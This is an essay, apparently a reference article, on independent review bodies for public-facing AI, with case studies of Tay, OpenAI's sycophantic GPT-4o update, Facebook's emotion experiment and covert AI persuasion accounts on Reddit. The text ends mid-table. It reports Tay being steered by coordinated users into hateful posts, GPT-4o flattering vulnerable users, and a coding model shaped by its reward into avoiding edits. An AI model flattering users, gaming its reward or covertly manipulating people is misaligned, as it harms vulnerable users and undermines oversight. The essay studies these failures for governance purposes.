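# Review bodies for deployed AI systems that interact with the public

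## What a review body is and what it has to decide

A review body judges whether and how anyone may use an AI system on the public, and its members come from outside the team that built the system. These systems talk to people or act on them, such as chatbots, driverless taxis, and software that ranks job applicants. The company that builds a system is its developer, and the company that uses it with the public is its deployer. One company may be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

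Developers already test their own products without a review body, and some invite outsiders to test them too. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) points out that the leading developers still largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public gets to read. An evaluation done on those terms may be honest, but readers of the published result have little way to tell. This has led to interest in more independent reviewers, from committees modeled on those at universities to independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government designates as qualified to assess AI systems.

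Such bodies differ a good deal, and five questions bring out most of the differences.

1. Who reviews? A panel of engineers and a panel that includes a nurse or a schoolteacher will worry about different things.
2. On what criteria? Some reviewers check a system against a written standard. Others weigh its risks against its benefits, which leaves more to judgement.
3. At what stage? Pre-deployment review happens before the public meets a system. Staged release widens a system's use, or loosens supervision of it, in steps that each depend on evidence from the last. Post-deployment monitoring collects evidence of harm and performance while people are using the system.
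4. With what powers? A company must carry out a binding decision. It may decline advice.
5. Who chooses and pays the reviewers?

The last question is how independent the reviewer is from the reviewed party in appointment, funding, access to evidence and publication. Kalkar and colleagues cite credit ratings as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could go to another. On their account, this shopping around did at least as much damage as the payment. That is mildly encouraging for AI, where the industry is the obvious source of funding, because a law can make companies pay for reviews without letting them choose the reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues would also let a reviewer report that the evidence was insufficient, so that no company could pass by withholding documents.

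### Why an approval can go stale

Reviewers in most fields judge something that stays more or less the same. Ordinary software comes close to this. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) describes how a developer usually tests code in-house, releases it in a fixed state, and has people who understand it well enough to trace an error to the code that caused it. A later patch changes the program, but whoever wrote it knows what it is for.

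A learning system is software whose behaviour changes after release. This can happen through live learning, in which the program changes itself as it runs, in response to how people use it. Miller and colleagues were discussing live learning when they wrote about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that lasted less than a day on Twitter in 2016. They argue that when a neural network keeps changing, even a competent developer cannot be confident of knowing how the system will behave.

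Live learning in this strict sense is still unusual in large language models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe current models as largely static, because a network that keeps learning new tasks tends to get worse at old ones. If researchers solve that problem, a model that was safe at release could drift, either because hostile users fed it bad data or because it accidentally lost its safety training. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for a released model to keep updating its own weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour), ranks the loss of certification as a bigger obstacle to such learning than computing time. Test reports, red-team reviews (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights, so they no longer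 describe the model once those weights change.

The more familiar route is an update trained on user feedback. The model stays fixed between versions, and the company uses people's reactions to train the next one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update of this kind that went wrong. In April 2025 the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It had passed internal review, where the standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the version because of the favourable results. Three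 days after completing the rollout, it began to withdraw the version entirely.

An outside board working from the same tests would probably have passed the update too, because no criterion made the testers' unease grounds for stopping a launch. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch.

Versions can also follow each other very quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning (training by reward) on real use. In a cycle of about five hours, the company collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights, and releases the result if its own tests find no significant regression. In one comparison, users sent about 3 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.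 But training also pushed Composer towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward scheme did not penalize code that the model never wrote. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the scheme. Hostile users are another difficulty. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for training a model on whatever the user writes next, and acknowledges that the method cannot by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones.

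Memory of a user changes a system's behaviour without changing its weights, because the system stores preferences or summaries of past conversations and adds them to its input later. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that this stored material can alter what a system refuses to do, or how far it defers to the user, after the underlying model has passed its safety evaluation. It also warns that a corrupted memory can carry errors from one session into the next. How often this happens is unclear. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. A reviewer's test on a fresh account may therefore be a poor guide to how the system behaves on an account with two years of history.

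Kalkar and colleagues therefore conclude that a finding should cover only one version of a model in one use, and that an updated model needs a new review. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will behave, similarly argues that one successful update is not evidence of lasting safety, because each change can undermine the assumptions behind earlier tests.

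Applied to the letter, this would overwhelm any reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues cite a figure of about one new model every two months from leading labs, and Composer's schedule allows four or five versions a day. A more workable approach is to approve a procedure for making changes along with the version under review. The reviewer would decide which tests the company repeats after an update, how large a change sends the system back for review, and who may restore an older version. *Context Scaling* calls for much of what this would require, including numbered versions of both memories and models, and separate records for undoing changes to each. Deciding what counts as a large change remains the hard part, because a company can misjudge it in advance, as OpenAI did when it expected its April update to be fairly subtle.

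### People who chose the system and people who did not

Someone who opens a chatbot has chosen to use it. A pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless taxi has made no such choice, and neither has a job applicant whose CV goes through ranking software before any person sees it. Miller and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fatal Tesla crash, in which the car's autopilot failed to distinguish a white tractor-trailer from the sky. The Tesla driver, who died, had opted into what they regard as an experiment on public roads. The truck driver had not. (The autopilot was not a learning system, as they acknowledge, so the point does not depend on learning.)

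A reviewer can count clear warnings and an easy way to leave as partial protection for people who choose to use a system, but these do little for people who didn't choose it, such as pedestrians. The reviewer has to decide how much risk is tolerable on their behalf, which makes the case for binding powers stronger. The level of review should depend on how a model is used rather than on the model itself. Kalkar and colleagues note that one model may both draft emails and screen job applicants, and that only the screening may warrant independent evaluation.

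Choice also comes in degrees. A lonely fourteen-year-old who uses a companion chatbot, one designed to sustain a social or emotional relationship, has chosen it only in a limited sense. People using ChatGPT in late April 2025 had chosen an earlier version of it. OpenAI had not gone out of its way to announce the update because it thought the change was small.

### Institutions that already do this kind of work

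A licensing regulator is a public authority whose permission a company needs before it may sell a product or run a service. It judges the product or service before release, using criteria set by law, and its refusal is binding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Industry pays for much of this work. Under a 1992 act, as Kalkar and colleagues recount, drug companies' fees fund the FDA's review of their clinical trials. But a company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot apply to a different US regulator instead.

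An auditor checks a system or an organization against stated criteria and reports the results. The report is usually not binding, and investors, customers or regulators decide what to do about it. In finance, the company under audit normally hires the auditor, so American law regulates auditors too. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, funded by compulsory fees on companies, inspects auditors' work, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. These safeguards don't help if the criteria are weak, because a firm can then pass even an honest audit.

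An accident investigator starts work after harm has occurred. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of air crashes and other serious transport accidents, then publishes its findings and recommendations. It can demand evidence, but it cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. Because it is separate from the agencies that regulate transport, it can criticize them as freely as it criticizes manufacturers. This model suits robotaxis better than hiring software, because a crash is easy to notice, while a program that turns down suitable applicants may leave no sign that would prompt an investigation.

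An advisory board is a group, usually of outside experts, that a company or agency asks for its opinion. A company that sets one up generally appoints the members, pays them and decides what they see, and it is free to decline their advice. The board can act quickly and take up questions that no statute covers, but its influence depends on management's goodwill or on the embarrassment that a public disagreement would cause.

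A research ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB). Its principles come from *The Belmont Report* (1979), written by a national commission that Congress created after abuses of research subjects drew public attention. One of the report's examples is the Tuskegee study, in which researchers deprived poor rural Black men of effective treatment for syphilis to avoid interrupting the project.

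The report names three principles and attaches a practical requirement to each. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. It requires informed consent, which depends on adequate information, comprehension and a voluntary decision. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms, so somebody has to assess risks and benefits before the work begins. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who enjoys the results. It forbids choosing subjects merely because they are easy to reach or manipulate, which describes the users of a free app fairly well.

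The binding rules are in Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). An IRB needs at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. Members with a conflicting interest may supply information but may not take part in the review. This is a fairly weak form of independence, since four members of a five-person board may be employees of the institution. However, the IRB has strong powers to approve a study, demand changes, refuse it, or later suspend it, and the institution's officials cannot approve a study that the IRB has not approved.

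Section 46.111 sets the criteria. To approve a study, the IRB must find that:

- the design minimizes risks to subjects;
- the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, including the importance of the knowledge;
- the selection of subjects is equitable;
- researchers will seek and document informed consent, except where the rules allow a waiver;
- the plan, where appropriate, monitors the data for safety and protects subjects' privacy;
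- the study has additional safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children.

Two IRB rules would matter a great deal for AI. When weighing risks, an IRB should leave aside the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. A broad reading of this rule would keep a board from considering some of what people fear most about chatbots. Researchers must also keep to the approved plan until the IRB has approved any amendment, unless they need to remove an immediate hazard. A single experienced member can approve minor amendments, but a model on Composer's update schedule could still hardly operate under this rule unless the board had approved the updating itself as part of the plan.

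These rules don't apply to most AI products. They cover research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and they define research as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Institutions have more latitude with other research. For example, the University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations* (2026) allows its IRB to adapt the federal criteria for minimal-risk studies with no federal connection. The Belmont Report holds that a new or untested procedure is not automatically research, but also that an activity with any element of research should be reviewed. A company that releases a chatbot partly to find out how the public will talk to it falls somewhere between those two statements.

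## Microsoft's Tay and the call for ethics boards for learning software

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, largely to find out how people would talk to it. The chatbot had the persona of a nineteen-year-old American girl, and the company hoped it would pick up casual speech from the people who wrote to it. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its replies to individual users, and that chatbots like it were still research projects that might never become products.

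Microsoft had some grounds for confidence in Tay. Its earlier chatbot, Xiaoice, was already talking with 15 million people in China and had caused no major trouble there. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, wrote afterwards that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. The team then chose Twitter because Tay could learn from a massive number of people there.

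*Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened next. Each new conversation went into a database, and the model trained itself on the additions. On the first evening Tay told a user that "humans are super cool". Before noon the next day it was tweeting that it hated feminists and that Hitler was right. Some users had worked out how the bot learned and were deliberately sending it racist messages. Microsoft staff began editing its tweets, which set off a protest under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. They took Tay offline after sixteen hours and more than 96,000 tweets. On 30 March the team accidentally released Tay again while testing it, and the bot repeatedly sent the same message to more than 200,000 news feeds.

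Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability that Microsoft overlooked, and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. It is unclear how much of the damage came from learning. Tay had a "repeat after me" feature, and Neowin reported that some of the hateful tweets were users' own words, which Tay had posted on request. A program with the same feature and no ability to learn would have posted them too, though Rivas and colleagues believe that Tay also absorbed these phrases into its vocabulary.

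### Four imperatives

In 2008, Miller and colleagues argued that not knowing what an artificial agent will eventually do is an ethical lapse. In 2011, they wrote that they would rather such agents were "boringly predictable". Their 2017 paper on Tay sets out four imperatives for developers whose software learns from the public.

Miller and colleagues want developers to control the environment in which the software first learns. Microsoft could have recruited volunteers, regulated what they said to Tay, and changed one variable at a time. They contrast Tay with Candid, a social network whose software learned to score users' posts and held back the most negative. Candid's software also learned about conversation, but it never spoke in public, so a mistake affected only the person whose post it blocked.

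Miller and colleagues also want better law, including "something akin to institutional review boards" for all learning software that interacts with the general public. They cite the fatal Tesla crash, in which the truck driver had never agreed to take part in a trial of Autopilot. They worry that developers and enthusiasts are too close to the decision about how much risk is acceptable for everyone else. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the federal road safety agency does not approve new features before sale. Autopilot therefore had even less outside review than Miller and colleagues supposed when they wrote that the agency had approved it, probably with less scrutiny than an ethics board would have applied.

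The third imperative is exceptional transparency and humility. A review board must have all the details of a system, "but especially about what is not known". This is an unusual request because a company seeking approval normally describes the tests its product has passed. Tay's list of unknowns might have included how the bot would respond to a large crowd working together to corrupt it. However, developers can list only the gaps they have noticed, and they have a reason to keep the list short.

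Developers should test and filter learning software more than ordinary software, and allow longer lead times. Miller and colleagues think people should have monitored Tay for at least its first 24 hours, closely enough to stop the offensive tweets before the public saw them. Tay was posting about a hundred tweets a minute, so this would have taken either a large staff or a much smaller launch, which seems the better idea.

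### Whether makers can know what their software will do

Miller and colleagues do not set out their case for review boards as a formal argument, but it comes down to three premises:

1. The makers of learning software cannot know how it will behave after the public has taught it.
2. To release software without knowing how it will behave is to experiment on the people who meet it.
3. Experiments on people need approval from someone other than the experimenter.

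If all three are true, learning software needs outside approval before release.

The claim about what makers can know is in tension with the paper's title, *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson took a view closer to the title's, writing in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that Microsoft should have known better because the established standard for such bots was already higher. The two positions are partly compatible. Anyone familiar with Twitter could have predicted that people would try to make Tay say something vile, even though nobody could have predicted its particular tweets. A review board can demand tests for foreseeable failures, but for unforeseeable ones it can only insist on a small launch and a quick way to stop the software.

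Xiaoice's record supports the premise better than Tay's failure does. Microsoft had evidence from millions of users of Xiaoice, a similar system, but it was a poor guide to how a different population would behave. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Tay might have succeeded on a better-moderated site, such as the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. If so, a board would have to review the system and the place of release together.

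The premise is also too narrow, because software that does not learn while in use can still surprise its makers. A board with authority over only learning software would not review it.

### Whether a release is an experiment

Miller and colleagues take their notion of an experiment from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to readily judge its social benefits and risks. By this definition, Google Glass was experimental, but a new bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only one respect. Engineers have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years, but that is very little experience for judging the storage of waste over 10,000 years.

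David Collingridge formulated the dilemma behind this in 1980. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is often too entrenched to change. Van de Poel doubts that better forecasting will solve this, and prefers introducing technologies gradually and watching what happens.

One objection is that this stretches the word "experiment". *Editors' Overview* (Doorn, Spruit and Robaey, 2016) summarizes several replies to van de Poel's approach. Sven Ove Hansson separates scientific experiments from other kinds of observation, and Peter Kroes argues that experimental control loses its standard meaning when the object of study is a technology in use in society. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, notes that the legal definition of research is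 also narrow. Restaurants cannot be sure how customers will react to a new menu, but few people would say they need an ethics board.

This is the weakest point in the argument. In the second premise, "experiment" means any venture with an uncertain outcome, but the third premise is plausible mainly for studies that expose people to risk in order to learn something. Such studies get outside review because the researcher wants the knowledge and someone else bears the risk. Tay fits that description better than most products, since Microsoft said it expected to learn from the public. Miller and colleagues think a university board would probably have objected to Tay, but they acknowledge that American law did little to make companies like Microsoft follow similar protocols.

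Van de Poel has a way round the problem, which is to borrow the principles of research ethics without claiming that every release is research. He went through the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US federal criteria article by article, and matched their requirements to four principles: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. He then rewrote the requirements for technologies, which gave him sixteen conditions. Among other things, developers should:

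- exhaust other reasonable means of learning about the risks first;
- monitor the effects, and be able and willing to stop;
- scale up deliberately, so that early mistakes stay small;
- inform the people affected, and let them influence the trial and withdraw from it;
- protect vulnerable people, or make sure that they particularly benefit;
- keep harm reversible, or compensate for it where that is impossible.

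He offers these as a framework for argument rather than a checklist, and allows that stronger moral reasons can override any of them.

By these standards Microsoft did reasonably well on prior testing and willingness to stop, but badly on scaling up, because it went from user studies to all of Twitter in one step. It could delete the tweets, but people had already shared them widely. Wolter Pieters and colleagues, whose work Doorn and colleagues also summarize, add that writers on social experiments have mostly considered accidents, and that deliberate attacks call for extra conditions. A board reviewing Tay would have needed a member who knew how people abuse software.

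### Consent, bystanders and the limits of committees

Informed consent is central to research ethics, but van de Poel thinks it works badly for new technologies. Developers may be unable to identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if they could, requiring each person's consent would give everyone a veto, however large the benefit to society. The information a rational person would want before consenting may also not exist yet. He replaces individual consent with approval by "democratically legitimized bodies" and relies on his other conditions to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people for its own benefit. His argument supports outside approval, but a company-appointed panel of experts would hardly count as democratically legitimized.

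Bystanders are a more awkward problem for Miller and colleagues, because the boards they want to copy have no clear duty to protect people outside a study. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, US standards set no specific limits on the risks that a study may impose on non-participants, and do not require their consent. In a study that deliberately infects volunteers with a disease, for example, the volunteers can refuse to take part, but neighbours who might catch it have no say. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch finds this hard to reconcile with the apparent moral equality of participants and bystanders. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* reports that some writers question whether boards should consider third parties at all. An exact copy of an IRB might therefore have protected the Tesla driver and ignored the truck driver. Miller and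 colleagues could reply that "something akin to" an IRB need not be an exact copy, and that a law creating new boards could include bystanders from the start.

Committees may not be up to the work. Members of research boards usually serve part-time alongside other jobs. In *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Review in a Soft Law Environment*, Jordan (2021) lists common complaints about such boards, including slow and rigid procedures, costs that eat into research grants, members chosen to produce a particular outcome, and capture by powerful interests. Researchers are also tempted to evade a board that lacks enough resources or a proper appeals process. Jordan adds that people who call for AI review boards tend to borrow the idea of an ethics board without the legal authority that makes one effective. More money and full-time staff would help with the delays, but only legislation can supply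 that authority.

### A committee modelled on biosafety

Jordan's own 2019 proposal starts from a different review body, the institutional biosafety committee. These committees were one result of concerns in the mid-1970s, when biologists learning to combine DNA from different organisms called for a voluntary moratorium on some of their own work. The committees review such research where it is done. Biosafety rules sort organisms and toxins into four risk groups, and the committees apply more scrutiny to the higher groups. Jordan prefers this model partly because IRBs, which work with vaguer ideas of risk, can make very different demands of similar studies.

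Jordan suggests four comparable groups for AI:

| Risk group | Possible effect on people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to their welfare or capacity to make decisions | A game that adapts to the player |
| 2 | Limited interference, if nobody takes precautions in time | Diagnostic software that erodes doctors' own skill |
| 3 | Significant interference with decisions, welfare or sense of self | An AI that bonds emotionally with people |
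| 4 | Irreparable interference, with remedies a long way off | A self-replicating superintelligence |

Researchers would only have to notify the local committee of projects in the lowest group. Projects in the next group would need its approval, and those in the top two would also go to a federal committee. Each local committee would have at least seven human members with expertise in designing and programming AI, at least one of them with no tie to the institution. Jordan would add a member to speak "for" AI as its capabilities grow. A public registry would list projects, as registries of clinical trials do, and a named official at each institution would answer for its decisions. The money could come from overheads on research grants or from fees for each review.

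Tay would probably have gone to both committees. Jordan's higher categories include releasing a "self-correcting" system into a networked environment with minimal controls, which fairly describes a chatbot learning from Twitter. Sorting projects by risk also partly addresses the complaint about delay, since most would need little or no review.

The design has weaknesses. Six of the seven members could work for the institution under review, and none has to be a psychologist or a nurse. Jordan modeled the federal tier on a national committee that held public hearings on risky DNA research, but that committee had lost this role in April 2019, when the government gave it a broader remit to discuss new technologies. The analogy with biology is also imperfect. Biologists can keep a frozen virus in the same risk group for some time because its infectious dose is fairly stable, whereas a company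 can change a chatbot's personality in an afternoon, and the change may be harmless to most users but bad for a few.

### What happened inside OpenAI in April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 did not learn while people used it, so it falls outside Miller and colleagues' definition of learning software. However, users had shaped it through their ratings.

OpenAI tested its updates in several ways. Standard tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, but also covered answers about suicide and health. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Experienced staff also chatted with each version in what they called a "vibe check", the only test that raised doubts about the April update.

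*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail. Engineers had built many candidates and narrowed them down by their scores for intelligence and safety. One, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Management released it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it did too much to prolong conversations and praised people extravagantly.

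Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A reviewer with access to the company's messages could have settled the matter, but nobody outside OpenAI had that access.

OpenAI could have found the missing test for sycophancy without much difficulty. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points to public sets of test questions, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022. OpenAI's own published rules for its models included "don't be sycophantic".

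ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In one reply that Georgetown Law collected, the chatbot told someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls that it was proud of them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the release, then restored the previous version of the model.

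That version, known as GG, had problems too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Since March, Altman had been receiving puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, but they are more of a reason to doubt the decision to keep GG, since HH was available for too short a time to account for most of them.

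### What a review body could have changed

The episode only partly supports the claim that makers cannot know what their software will do. OpenAI says that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the sycophancy. Such an interaction would have been hard to predict. But sycophancy was a known problem, tests for it existed, and some staff had noticed it.

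The claim that a release is an experiment fits OpenAI's update better than it fit Tay, because an A/B test has a comparison group and a measured outcome. OpenAI measured whether people liked the update and came back, not whether it was good for them. The previous autumn, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or troubled people use ChatGPT more, but a rise in daily visits was still weak evidence that the update was helping anyone.

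An outside board could have done better than OpenAI's internal review by requiring companies to show a test for every rule they publish about their model's behaviour. Reviewers could have found the gap by comparing OpenAI's rules with its list of tests, without any special insight into neural networks. The list of unknowns that Miller and colleagues demanded would also have helped, because OpenAI would have had to pass on its testers' doubts. A psychiatrist on the board might well have asked what the model would tell someone in a manic episode.

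A standing board could have handled the workload, since OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. The stronger objection is that users noticed the flattery within a day or two, before most committees could have met. But that was a crude case, and the milder sycophancy of GG had been in use since late March. A board could have insisted on testing GG before OpenAI restored it.

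All of this depends on the board's powers. OpenAI's management had already overruled its specialists and could have overruled an advisory board too. A board with binding powers could have held the update back until OpenAI had tested it for sycophancy. A board that could only publish its opinion would at least have made the disagreement public before the launch.

Outside review would also have been useful after the withdrawal. Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It wanted to know who had authorized the release, what score an update needed to pass, and how OpenAI had told users about the advice they had been given.

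In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general raised similar concerns in a letter to 13 AI companies. According to the text on the Iowa Attorney General's website, sycophantic and delusional outputs had harmed children, the elderly and people with mental illness, as well as people with no prior vulnerabilities. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) reports that the attorneys general asked for safety tests, recall procedures with a proven record, named executives responsible for the problem, and independent audits. Storyboard18 reports that they wanted academic and civil society groups to be able to evaluate systems before release, without the company's approval. The letter could not compel any of this, but it listed laws that the companies might be breaking, which the attorneys general could try to enforce in court.

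## How research ethics boards handled the Facebook and Reddit experiments

Four years before Miller and colleagues called for ethics boards for learning software, the law professor Ryan Calo suggested boards for companies that study their customers. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, Calo (2013) pointed out that a company can record what people do on its website, buy more data about them from brokers, and design the pages on which they make their choices, while its customers know very little about the company. Often this is harmless, because the company only wants to find out what people like and sell it to them. But some banks had used software to time transactions so that customers paid more overdraft fees, and Calo expected subtler tricks. A food company might work out when a particular dieter's willpower was lowest and send an advertisement then.

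A company could run such an experiment to profit at dieters' expense without first justifying it to an IRB, which an academic would have to do even if the aim was to help dieters.

Calo imagined that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection in the United States, or perhaps industry itself, would commission a statement of principles comparable to the Belmont Report. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees with different training, such as law and engineering, and give it fixed rules. He proposed this instead of IRBs because he thought companies have to move quickly, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. The committee would mainly ask whom a project served. It could quickly approve work that clearly aimed to help customers, but would look harder at, say, a study of how long cinema audiences will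 sit through advertisements before they demand their money back.

Companies would gain some protection from scandal, since a board might catch an objectionable project before the press did. The FTC might also agree not to pursue companies whose boards were robust and open enough. Calo thought the most important gain was legitimacy for studying people for profit.

A board of employees might be good at avoiding scandals, but it may have less reason to stop a profitable project that customers would never notice, like the well-timed snack advertisement. Calo expected many attempts to game the system, and he offered the boards only as a thought experiment.

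*Beyond the Common Rule* (Polonetsky, Tene and Jerome, 2015) developed the idea and argued that the boards should be free of pressure from management and marketing teams. It answered the charge that such boards are an industry ploy to avoid legislation by arguing that a board at least leaves a record of the company's reasoning for investigators to read later. By then the White House had put a version of the idea into a draft privacy bill. The bill would have let a company use personal data in unexpected ways without asking people if an FTC-approved board found that the benefits outweighed the risks. Consumer advocates thought the bill gave companies too much leeway, industry complained of red tape, and the bill never became law.

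### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people, the streams of friends' posts that its software selects for each user. The software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list of emotional words. Facebook then showed some users fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer of the negative ones. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out of a given viewing, though it stayed on the friend's own page. For control groups, Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random.

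Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory, and Cornell University professor Jeffrey Hancock published the results in June 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts showed an even smaller change in the opposite direction. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that, at Facebook's size, such an effect could still alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

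An effect this small is only slightly reassuring, because the experiment counted words, which are an imperfect guide to mood, and an average over so many people could hide a bad week for a few of them. Facebook had not asked any of them individually for consent. The paper relied on their acceptance of the company's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts, as informed consent. At the time, the policy mentioned using data to keep Facebook's services safe but did not mention "research". The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer, who has defended the experiment, considers the wording of such documents close to morally irrelevant because virtually nobody reads them. Meyer (2018), in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*, adds that many users did not know that software had always chosen what appeared in their feeds, so the experiment looked like a much bigger intrusion to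 them than to Facebook's staff.

Cornell's IRB did not review the Facebook experiment as research on human subjects. The university explained that Facebook had conducted it independently and that Hancock had seen only results, not data that identified individuals. The board therefore concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in human research. Cornell based its decision on who handled the data, which makes sense when the main risk is a breach of privacy. In this case the main risk came from Facebook's changes to users' feeds, and the paper lists Hancock among the people who designed the experiment.

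The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an editorial expression of concern in July 2014. It acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human subjects, but said the company's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that Facebook later admitted it had gone about the study the wrong way.

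### The gap in the American rules

Universities review more research than the federal rules, known as the Common Rule, require. Meyer reports that nearly every academic and nonprofit research institute sends all its research on people to an IRB, whether or not it is federally funded. Even a professor with no federal grant therefore normally faces a review that a company with hundreds of millions of users does not. By 2016 Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year. A user of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was typically in about fifteen experiments at once.

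Congress could apply the Common Rule to companies, but Meyer shows that this would cover less than one might expect. A company that tests a change only to improve its own product is not seeking generalizable knowledge, so its work counts as quality improvement rather than research, even if users experience the same thing they would in a research study. Facebook's experiment arguably served both purposes, since the company learned about the harm its feed might do and the results contributed to social psychology. If Facebook had written up the results differently, or kept them to itself, the experiment could easily have passed as quality improvement.

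The rule also does not cover much ordinary data analysis. If researchers study only existing records, and an agreement keeps them from the key that links code numbers to names, the work does not involve "human subjects".

Even a board with jurisdiction might well have let Facebook run its experiment without users' consent. As Polonetsky and colleagues explain, an IRB could waive consent if a study posed no more than minimal risk, the waiver did not adversely affect people's rights and welfare, and the research could not practicably be done without it. Where appropriate, the researchers also had to inform people afterwards. Meyer thinks that much company research would qualify, because telling people about a behavioural experiment tends to spoil it. If an IRB had approved Facebook's experiment on those terms, the practical difference would have been a message to 689,003 people explaining what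 had happened, which would have been worthwhile but much less than many of Facebook's critics wanted.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to take part in debates on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post opinions, invite others to argue against them, and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Because universities have ethics committees, this experiment ought to have gone better than Facebook's.

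*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes a system that screened out posts requiring knowledge of recent events and assigned the rest at random to one of three conditions. Language models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winning reply, usually after about fifteen minutes so that it did not look automatic. In the personalized condition, a separate model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

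| Condition | What the replies drew on | Share of comments that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | The post and the guesses about its author | 18% (13–25%) |
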